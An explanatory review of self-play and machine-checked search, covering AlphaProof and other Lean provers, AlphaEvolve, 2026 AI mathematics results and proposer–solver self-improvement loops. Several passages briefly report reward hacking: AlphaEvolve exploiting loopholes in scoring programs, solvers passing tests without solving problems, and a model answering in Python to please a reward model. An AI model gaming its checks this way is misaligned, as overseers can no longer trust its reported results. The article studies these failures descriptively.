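Some tasks have no opponent. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the aim is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. A program can measure any route exactly, but a length of 412 km doesn't show whether the route is a good one.

*Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) turns problems with no opponent, such as finding a short route, into contests by comparing each result with the program's earlier ones. Suppose a new route has to beat the 25th shortest of the program's last 100, which was 420 km. A route of 412 km then counts as a win and one of 430 km as a loss. As the program improves, the length it has to beat gets shorter. This reproduces one benefit of self-play in board games, an opponent of about the right strength.

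The comparison is fair only if the problems are about equally hard. When the cities are close together, even a poor route will be short, and the program may get credit for luck. Laterre and colleagues analyse how problems of varying difficulty and different thresholds for winning affect learning. The program also can't tell how far its route is from the best possible one, and if it stops improving, it will still win about a quarter of the time.

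Ranked reward is also not the only option. MuZero learned one-player Atari games directly from their points.

### Driving

There is no exact check for whether someone drove correctly. Designers can reward a simulated car for reaching its destination and penalise it for crashing or leaving the road, but they have to decide how much each outcome counts.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried self-play on this problem in *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play* (2025). They filled a very fast simulator, Gigaflow, with vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists that all followed one policy. The policy learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any human driving data. The traffic around it improved as the policy did, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum.

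The policy set records on three driving benchmarks, and *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites over 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, meaning collisions or leaving the road. The policy was driving among copies of itself, so the distance figure has the same limitation as a self-play score in Hanabi. The benchmarks are better evidence about driving with humans, since they include recorded human traffic. Driving with humans may be easier than playing Hanabi with them because lanes and traffic lights already supply many of the conventions.

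*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* also describes an attempt to work towards Gigaflow's results with other software, with the eventual aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The policies didn't match Gigaflow's. This suggests that the training method is hard to transfer, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because the researchers had made major changes to the training.

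The approach depends heavily on the simulator, since a policy can learn to avoid only the accidents that the simulator contains. Recent projects have tried to make the simulated world less convenient in several ways:

- Perception: Gigaflow gives each driver an exact description of its surroundings, which according to *Pictura* (2026) hardly any real sensors could supply. Both *Pictura* and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) train with views like those from a camera.
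- Maps: Gigaflow's roads were all synthetic, as *TerraZero* points out.
- Other road users: everyone in Gigaflow moves according to the same equations, including pedestrians. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own ways of moving, their own rewards and their own goals.

A more realistic simulator would not solve the problem of getting along with humans. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that a policy which maximises its reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Its remedy is much like that of Diplodocus. During self-play, a separate model trained on human driving rewards the policy for behaving as a person might.

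## How far have search and machine checking gone in mathematics and algorithm design?

AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics. In November 2026, computers checked all 17 million lines of the proof before any mathematician understood it. In 2024, a system built on AlphaZero's method had earned a silver-medal score at a mathematics competition for school students. The 2026 results came from general language models rather than a bigger version of that system. In most of the publicly described cases, a proof checker certified the finished proof instead of guiding the search.

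### Proving a theorem as a game

The proof assistant Lean gives the exact consequences of every action, whereas a driving simulator only approximates real traffic. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues described in full in November 2025, treats proving as a one-player game in Lean. Its moves are tactics, which it writes as lines of text. Lean runs each one and returns either the new state of the proof or an error. AlphaProof continues until it finds a proof or reaches its computing limit.

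AlphaProof gives every tactic a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several independent subgoals, all of them need proofs, but only the longest branch determines the score. For example, to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic assumes "P and Q", another splits the goal into Q and P, and each of those takes one more tactic to prove. The proof has four tactics, but its longest branch has three, so the value of the starting state is −3.

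The hardest subgoal sets the value. Hubert and colleagues used the longest branch, rather than the total steps across all subgoals, because it encourages the program to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. Two subgoals of four steps each score better than one of two steps and one of six, though both pairs total eight.

The search builds an AND–OR tree, which has the same structure as a forced win in a board game. At an ordinary state, one successful tactic is enough (OR). When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, the program has to prove all of them (AND). The search therefore favours the unproven subgoal that looks hardest, because work on the easier ones is wasted if that one can't be proved.

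A network with 3 billion parameters guides the search by reading the state, suggesting tactics and estimating how many steps remain. The number of possible tactics is unlimited, unlike the moves in chess, so the program samples a handful from the network. It discards those that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same state. If the search keeps returning to a state, the program samples more tactics there.

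AlphaProof also keeps a single search tree for the whole proof attempt, so it can return to any earlier state and never has to commit to a move. AlphaZero has to commit to each move before its opponent can reply, but a proof in Lean has no opponent.

### Where the problems come from

Every ordinary game of chess starts from the same position, and a program that plays both sides gets an endless supply of new positions from it. Hubert and colleagues stress that mathematics has no such starting point. A program working on one theorem won't come across all the others, so it needs a large and varied collection of statements to prove.

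People have written far too few of these problems in Lean, so the team trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language, starting from about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. The model produced many versions of each problem, turning roughly a million problems into 80 million formal statements.

The translations were often wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the system translated 60% correctly on the first try. But AlphaProof can attempt to prove or disprove any statement, even if it doesn't match the original problem. For example, if the translator drops "positive" from a problem about positive integers, the new statement may be false, and the program can learn from disproving it.

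A scheduler called the matchmaker chose the statements and decided at random whether the program should try to prove or disprove each one. It favoured new statements and those the program solved only some of the time. It gave low priority to statements the program always proved or never solved, and it allowed more search after failures. This kept the problems at about the right difficulty, as an equally strong opponent does in chess.

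AlphaProof started with more than the rules. Its network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 tactics in human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library. In the main phase of training, 90% of the examples came from the program's own proofs and disproofs and 10% from Mathlib.

The program learned nothing from failed attempts, whereas AlphaZero learns from lost games too. AlphaZero also trains its policy to imitate the search's visit counts, which can be wrong. AlphaProof trains its policy on tactics from proofs that Lean has accepted, so each tactic is part of a correct proof, even if it is roundabout.

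The main phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days. Obtaining the problems therefore took more compute than learning to solve them, whereas AlphaZero got its chess positions as a by-product of playing.

After this training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions of the network couldn't reach that level even with far more search.

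### More search, or more training on one problem

When search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem itself. Gemini writes variants of the target statement, such as simpler cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems. Another program creates variants by systematically altering the hypotheses and goals. The most promising variants are used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands of variants. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these and the target, as in the main training phase, until it solves the target or uses up its compute budget.

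Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. They tested both approaches on three sets of problems: miniF2F, which comes mostly from school competitions; past IMO problems, except geometry; and problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Computation per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
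| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

These results don't show how much of the improvement in the last two rows came from learning, because test-time training also used far more computation. There is no row for search alone with 500 TPU-days, but we can estimate it roughly. Going from 2 minutes to 12 hours multiplied the computation by 360 and added about four percentage points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, search with 500 TPU-days would have reached about 56% on past IMO problems and 53% on Putnam problems, only two or three points below test-time training. The real advantage of test-time training is probably larger, since the gains from search usually shrink as the budget grows.

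### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind tried an earlier version of AlphaProof on the 2024 IMO. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these required an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all functions with some property. Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers to such problems, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones, leaving the right answers for it to prove.

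AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem after two to three days of test-time training on each, while the human contestants had nine hours for the whole competition. One of the three was the hardest problem in the competition, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

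AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, and it seems to be weak at combinatorics in general. With the full 500 TPU-days, it solved 76% of past IMO problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. Lean checks proofs equally strictly in all three subjects, so ease of checking can't explain the gap. The supply of training problems might explain part of it. The translator got 81% of the algebra problems right in the test but only 33% of the combinatorics problems, so AlphaProof probably trained on fewer realistic combinatorics problems.

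### Later provers with and without search

Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. Its core is again a tree search in Lean with a learned policy and value. The search detects when two routes lead to the same state, to avoid repeating work. The language model reasons in ordinary words before choosing a tactic.

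Aristotle also has an outer loop for planning:

1. The language model writes an informal proof and breaks it into a series of lemmas, each with a short proof.
2. It translates the lemmas into Lean and corrects any errors that Lean reports.
3. The tree search tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem.
4. If the theorem is still unproven, the model revises the plan, knowing which lemmas the search managed to prove.

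Lean therefore guides both Aristotle's individual steps and its overall plan. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle can retrain while attempting a problem, but it learns from its searches on that problem and its lemmas, whereas AlphaProof learns from a huge set of variants of the problem.

An experimental OpenAI language model reached the same level at the 2025 IMO without Lean. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, as did a Google DeepMind system. According to Scientific American, the OpenAI model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its proofs. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's team used general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks instead of formal verification tools. So reaching this level didn't require an exact checker during the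 search or, apparently, as the main source of training rewards.

Small, search-based provers still exist, partly because other researchers can afford to study them. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) closely followed AlphaProof's search but used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. The program solved 50.8% of miniF2F problems with 16 attempts at each. Its main training took 45 hours on eight graphics processors, plus two machines to run Lean. NanoProof isn't strong enough for IMO or Putnam problems.

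Kripner and Straka distinguish provers that receive Lean's response after every step from those that write a whole proof before checking it. The best whole-proof system they cite, ByteDance's Seed-Prover, solved 99.6% of miniF2F, the same as AlphaProof at its largest compute budget. Seed-Prover also relies heavily on Lean's feedback to improve its proofs. Kripner and Straka point out that nobody knows whether a small network with classical search can compete with a large language model when both use the same amount of computation.

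The NanoProof researchers also warn that a tool many programs use to communicate with Lean sometimes accepted invalid proofs. NanoProof's final proofs were not at risk, because the researchers exported each one and checked it separately. AlphaProof likewise reruns each finished proof in a fresh copy of Lean and checks that it uses only the three standard axioms.

### Objects that a program can score

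Some mathematical discoveries are objects, such as an arrangement of shapes or a recipe for a calculation, and a program can score these without a proof checker. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, from 2022, searched for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The usual method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Applying his method twice reduces the count for two 4 × 4 matrices from 64 to 49.

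AlphaTensor turned this into another one-player game for AlphaZero's method. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the array and corresponds to one multiplication in the algorithm. The program wins when every entry is zero, and fewer moves make a faster algorithm. Anyone can check the result exactly by repeating the subtractions.

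AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with just 47 multiplications in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. It treated the search for a method as a game with about 3 × 10^14 possible moves per turn, too many for exhaustive search.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind released in 2025, searches over computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores the results. A language model proposes changes to the code, the scoring program runs each new version, and AlphaEvolve stores it in a database. The best programs go back into the model's prompts as examples to improve on. The language model's weights don't change during this loop, so it is search rather than self-play training.

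One of these evolved programs found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices using 48 multiplications. That is one more than AlphaTensor's method uses, but it also works for ordinary and complex numbers, where the record had been Strassen's 49. Later in 2025, a team that included the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution for most of them and improved on it for several. It was also very good at finding loopholes in the team's scoring programs.

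This approach needs an object to score, such as a recipe for 4 × 4 matrices. A theorem about all matrices or all whole numbers covers infinitely many cases, so establishing it requires finding a proof.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that they can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward and gets longer and thinner as it speeds up.

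The proof came from a general internal model, not a specialised prover. OpenAI ran many copies of it as agents that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and send messages to others in their group. The search went roughly as follows:

1. On September 1, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite.
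2. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.
3. OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. Its Codex software collected the most useful ideas from each group, and staff passed these on in new prompts.
5. On September 5, about 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents found the proof.

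This was a search in the everyday sense: it tried many approaches and shifted resources towards the most promising one. But it had no fixed list of moves, and OpenAI doesn't mention a value network or any exact check on partial progress. After the proof was complete, GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or roughly 13 million each. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

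It isn't clear how much of the idea came from the search. OpenAI started the effort after its staff heard rumours of progress by others, who turned out to be the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method, although OpenAI's mathematician Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origin. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. The company couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely.

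### Hundreds of results from short prompts

A month later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. A typical October result therefore took about as much work as one of the 10,000 agents did on Navier–Stokes.

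Leech and colleagues also looked at what the release contained, as of October 10:

- The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it got results on around 9% of them.
- OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, and had solved special cases of another 27%.
- 42% came with a complete proof in Lean.
- 21% were counterexamples. The rest were mostly general proofs, for which there is no single object to score.

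The manuscripts without Lean proofs were less reliable. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science results, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours because of serious errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 had needed repairs by October 10, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These numbers are a minimum, since four days isn't long enough to read 722 research papers carefully.

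Any recipe for multiplying small matrices also works on blocks of larger ones. The work for n × n matrices grows roughly as a power of n, and mathematicians rate methods by that exponent. AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications give an exponent of about 2.78, and the human record was about 2.37. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a manuscript that lowers the record to 2.25. This result covers matrices of every size, while AlphaTensor looked for the best recipe at one fixed size.

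The most famous result concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The number of primes below x can therefore differ from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16 that is around 10^14, compared with about 10^8 under the Riemann hypothesis. The proof has a Lean version, in which the statement of the theorem is only nine lines long. The proof did not come from the standard procedure, so it may have taken far more than three hours of computation.

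In late November, OpenAI also released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is that any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron are joined by a path along its edges whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the polyhedron's size. A single polyhedron can't refute this, because a larger power would always allow for it. The disproof has to cover polyhedra of unlimited size, so a scoring program like AlphaEvolve's could not confirm it by testing examples. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that the proof had passed Lean's checks.

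### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, just over six weeks after OpenAI's partial result. The proof also covers a more general version. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude, in a very different way from most of OpenAI's October results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes many rounds of attempts in which Alpöge's own expertise played a major role, although by the end, in Alpöge's words, "Claude began to leave me in awe."

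Claude's attempts at a readable version came to over 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code, with no ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

Volunteers confirmed the proof in about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what they checked:

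1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof.

The last check is especially reassuring after the bug in Lean's kernel that July. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

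Human understanding still lags behind machine checking. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an independent recheck of all 175,187 files and an attempt to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical language. By November 22, the explanation was 265 pages long and reduced the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements, but it didn't prove any of them outright. A shorter version of the Lean proof followed on November 25.

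This is the clearest case so far of checking a finished object. The volunteers didn't have to follow Alpöge's reasoning or trust Claude, but their work provides no information about how Claude found the proof.

Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force.

### What is public about the training

AlphaProof's and NanoProof's developers have published their training methods in detail, and Harmonic has described Aristotle's more briefly. All three systems used Lean's checks to select which proofs the network learned from, and used Lean's responses to guide the search at every step.

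OpenAI has published much less about its 2026 model. According to its Navier–Stokes announcement, training began on August 28 and was still running when the agents found the proof, and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version during the work. The announcement doesn't describe the method. For the October release, OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, according to Leech and colleagues. The summaries are compressed, so they are weak evidence of how the model searched.

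Anthropic has used Lean in both ways. In August 2026, while working on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found a new result about the zeta function. Anthropic had two mathematicians examine the argument while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version, so Lean only certified a result Claude had already found.

In a separate project that month, a team of Claude agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic says that humans wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked the ones other agents had written, and proved them. Lean's feedback was presumably essential throughout, because the agents had to produce code that Lean would accept. But the theorem already had a human proof, so the agents did not have to discover that it was true.

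Quanta Magazine's account of the work on the Riemann hypothesis does not specify whether Claude used Lean's error messages to guide its attempts or translated the argument into Lean at the end.

Lean may have helped train a model even if the model later found a proof without it. A developer could reward a model for thousands of Lean proofs and then let it work in ordinary language, much as AlphaZero's network, trained with search, can choose decent moves without it. OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad team reportedly used no formal tools, but that was an earlier model. Until the laboratories say more about their training, we can't tell from the 2026 results how much of this ability depends on having an exact check that takes little compute.

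## Can language models improve by setting and solving their own problems?

Language models can improve by setting and solving their own problems, but in published experiments the gains usually stop after a few rounds, and accuracy often falls if training continues. AlphaProof's main training used translations of existing problems, but in a related group of systems a language model writes the problems as well as solving them. Most of the experiments used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

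### The proposer–solver loop

The proposer writes problems and the solver answers them. Usually both start as copies of one language model, and sometimes a single model plays both roles under different prompts. A typical round has five steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems.
2. The solver attempts each problem several times.
3. A verifier marks the attempts.
4. The solver trains on the marks, which makes answers like the successful ones more likely.
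5. The proposer trains on a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.

For the difficulty part of the proposer's reward, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, use

1 − |2p − 1|

where p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Suppose the solver makes ten attempts at each of these problems:

| Problem | Successes | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
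| 47 × 86 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 347 × 286 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 83,614,907 × 52,970,368 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proposer gets the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right half the time. As the solver improves, a problem such as 347 × 286 becomes easy and brings a lower reward, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

Such problems are also the most useful for training the solver, which learns nothing when all its attempts at a problem get the same mark. If each of G independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all get the same mark with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight attempts, this probability is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 92% when p is 0.01.

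### Running code

*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a Python interpreter as its verifier. Every problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of them from the others:

- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input.
- Abduction: find an input that makes the program produce a given output.
- Induction: write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

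Suppose the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, so that [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3]. For abduction, [1, 1, 3] is as good an answer as [3, 1, 3], and running the program confirms this. The proposer can set problems without solving them, because Python computes the answers. The check is weaker for induction, because it covers only the given examples.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports results for this method on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 46.4%, although it had practised on code.

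### Formal verification

A solver that trains on test results may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. The proposer writes a formal specification, and the solver writes a program and any proof Verus needs to confirm that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

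The experiment started with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and 274 specifications derived from human-written problems. The model never trained on human solutions. In each round, the solver made ten attempts at every specification, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the verified solutions. The proposer learned only from its prompt, which contained 12 earlier specifications labeled from "easy" to "impossible" and an instruction to write a new one at a chosen level. This gave loose control over difficulty. The solver succeeded in 55% of its attempts at "easy" problems and 36% at "hard" ones.

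On 78 separate programming problems, the trained solver succeeded on 25.3% of single attempts, compared with 11.0% after the same training without new problems. On the original 274 specifications, the success rates were 65.6% and 34.5%, but the solver had practised on those test problems.

Two further experiments help explain the gains. When Wilf and colleagues trained on every answer, whether or not Verus accepted it, the score on the 274 specifications fell from 65.6% to 31.8%, slightly lower than with no new problems. When they limited the proposer to 1,000 new problems, the score was 21.0% if it wrote them all at once and 42.3% if it wrote them over five rounds. So it helped to adapt the problems to the solver as it learned.

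Verus sometimes rejects a program that meets its specification, but it does not accept one that violates it. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained on accepted programs and did not penalise rejected ones. The specification can also be too weak. If it required only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

### States reached in an environment

Explorer-Zero trains models to carry out tasks with many steps, such as finding an object in a simulated house and putting it somewhere else. The starting state often doesn't show which tasks are possible, so the proposer explores first, then states a task and performs it. The system saves the final state. The solver starts from the same initial state and succeeds if its final state matches the saved one. Every task is possible because the proposer has already done it.

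The proposer also marks intermediate steps, and the solver gets partial credit for reaching them. Three failed attempts that complete zero, one and two steps get different scores, so the solver can still learn from them.

With this training, Qwen3-4B's success rate in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, rose from 17% to 85%. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 25% to 60%, compared with 63% when it was trained on human-written tasks.

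The check compares states, so it depends on how well the proposer's description matches the state the proposer saved. If the description were "tidy the kitchen", a solver could tidy it differently from the proposer and fail. The developers partly allow for this by treating interchangeable objects, such as two apples, as the same.

### Majority vote

In R-Zero (August 2025), a proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, and nothing outside the system checks the answers. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a share s of the answers match it, the proposer's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, minus a penalty for repetitive questions.

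Voting, which trains the solver on its most common answer, works if the solver is right 60% of the time, but if it is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, training reinforces the wrong answer. According to Li and colleagues, three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average from 42.6% to 49.1%.

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B only a short prompt naming a topic. With majority voting, its accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. For programming, they used five tests written by the proposer for each problem instead of majority voting, and a coding version of the model improved from 32% to 39%.

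These gains should be discounted somewhat. A control run that rewarded only the correct answer format reached 83% on multiplication and 55% on equations, so most of the improvement on equations may have come from formatting. Chen and colleagues also report the best test score from any point in each run, which would hide a later decline. Training the proposer added little, since the scores with an untrained proposer were 93% on multiplication and 56% on equations.

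In one of their sample solutions, the solver rounds 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 partway through a calculation, and so answers 235 instead of about 235.7. If it made the same mistake in most of its attempts, 235 would win the vote and be rewarded.

### A reward model

Requests such as "explain this to a beginner" have no single answer to vote on, so *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model, a network that scores how good a response is. One copy of Llama-3.2-3B writes the requests as the proposer and answers them as the solver, and the proposer's reward goes up when the solver's score goes down.

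The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons against the original, with GPT-4o as the judge. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. The original model wins a third of comparisons against itself and ties another third, so both methods gained about seven points.

This verifier was also the easiest to exploit. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when that was clearly unhelpful. The proposer's requests drifted too. After 1,000 training steps, one was for instructions to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres using only a scuba tank. Kuba and colleagues added a quality score from the original model to both players' rewards, and found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But the final win rate was barely higher, at 40.6% compared with 40.1% without the quality score.

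### How the verifiers compare

Li and colleagues compare several methods on the same models. They include SPIRAL, in which a language model plays zero-sum games against itself.

| Method | Practice material | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Absolute Zero | Code problems | 46.4% | 52.7% |
| SPIRAL | Games | 47.0% | – |
| R-Zero | Mathematics questions | 49.1% | 54.7% |

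These are averages on mathematics benchmarks. R-Zero has the weakest verifier and the highest scores, but it is the only one of the three that practised on mathematics questions, so the table is weak evidence of which verifier is best.

A comparison in *Explorer-Zero* suggests the opposite. A version of R-Zero that took a majority vote on the final state reached only 24% in ALFWorld, compared with Explorer-Zero's 85%. Some of Explorer-Zero's advantage comes from partial credit and how it finds its tasks. In AppWorld, the result was 29% when the proposer invented tasks without exploring and a majority vote served as the check. Exploring and demonstrating each task raised this to 46%, and adding intermediate steps raised it to 60%.

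The cleanest evidence is Wilf and colleagues' experiment without Verus, because it removed the check on solutions and kept the rest of the loop.

### The generation–verification gap

When a model judges its own answers, it can only learn from the judgments if they are better than its answers. The generation–verification gap measures this. Let U(x, y) be 1 if y is a correct answer to question x and 0 if it isn't. A model f that answers at random from its own distribution has an average score of

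J(f) = E[U(x, y)]

Now suppose that the model also gives each answer a weight w(x, y), which is high for answers that it judges to be good. Reweighting produces a new distribution:

f_w(y | x) ∝ w(x, y) · f(y | x)

The gap is J(f_w) − J(f). Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question, and four are correct. It then judges these answers and accepts three of the correct ones and one of the six wrong ones. Three of the four accepted answers are correct, so the score rises from 40% to 75% and the gap is 35 points. If the model had accepted half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, the score would have stayed at 40% and the gap would be zero.

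*Mind the Gap* (Yuda Song and colleagues, December 2024), an early measurement of the generation-verification gap, found no gap in small models. Among larger models, the gap grew with size.

Later work mostly supports the trend but makes the threshold less clear. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a model with 1 billion parameters failed to improve from its own feedback and often changed correct solutions into wrong ones. Models with 12 billion or more came closer to the results they could achieve with a perfect judge. A 4-billion-parameter model got better at logic puzzles with two or three characters, but couldn't progress to puzzles with six to eight using its own feedback. The same paper notes that other researchers have improved models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters.

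*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models by having them compare pairs of their own answers on tasks without a formal check. The trained model beat the original in 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and in 75.2% at 14 billion. Even the smallest model seems to have gained a little, so the minimum size for this training to work probably depends on the task and the type of judgment.

The gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to judge solutions also helps explain why progress slows. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models improvement as driven by this gap. As solving catches up with judging, both improve more slowly, and they may stop improving before the gap reaches zero. An outside verifier such as Verus isn't limited in this way, because its judgments don't depend on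 the language model's ability.

### What happens in longer runs

Many runs get worse rather than just slowing down. After three rounds of R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.1% in mathematics. Two rounds later, its average had fallen to 42.9%, almost back to its starting level.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and tested it on 500 separate problems, with eight attempts at each:

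| Round | Attempts correct | Problems solved at least once | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

By the end, the model was solving fewer problems and finding fewer ways to solve them. Performance under all six methods in the comparison, including Absolute Zero and R-Diverse, rose, levelled off and then declined over 15 rounds.

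### Problems that only look different

A farm has chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 28 legs in total. A car park has motorcycles and cars, with 10 vehicles and 28 wheels in total. The two problems are worded differently but lead to the same equations, x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28.

R-Zero's penalty for repetition misses this because it compares only the wording of questions, and only within the current batch. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to one from an earlier round. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% during training, even as the penalty fell.

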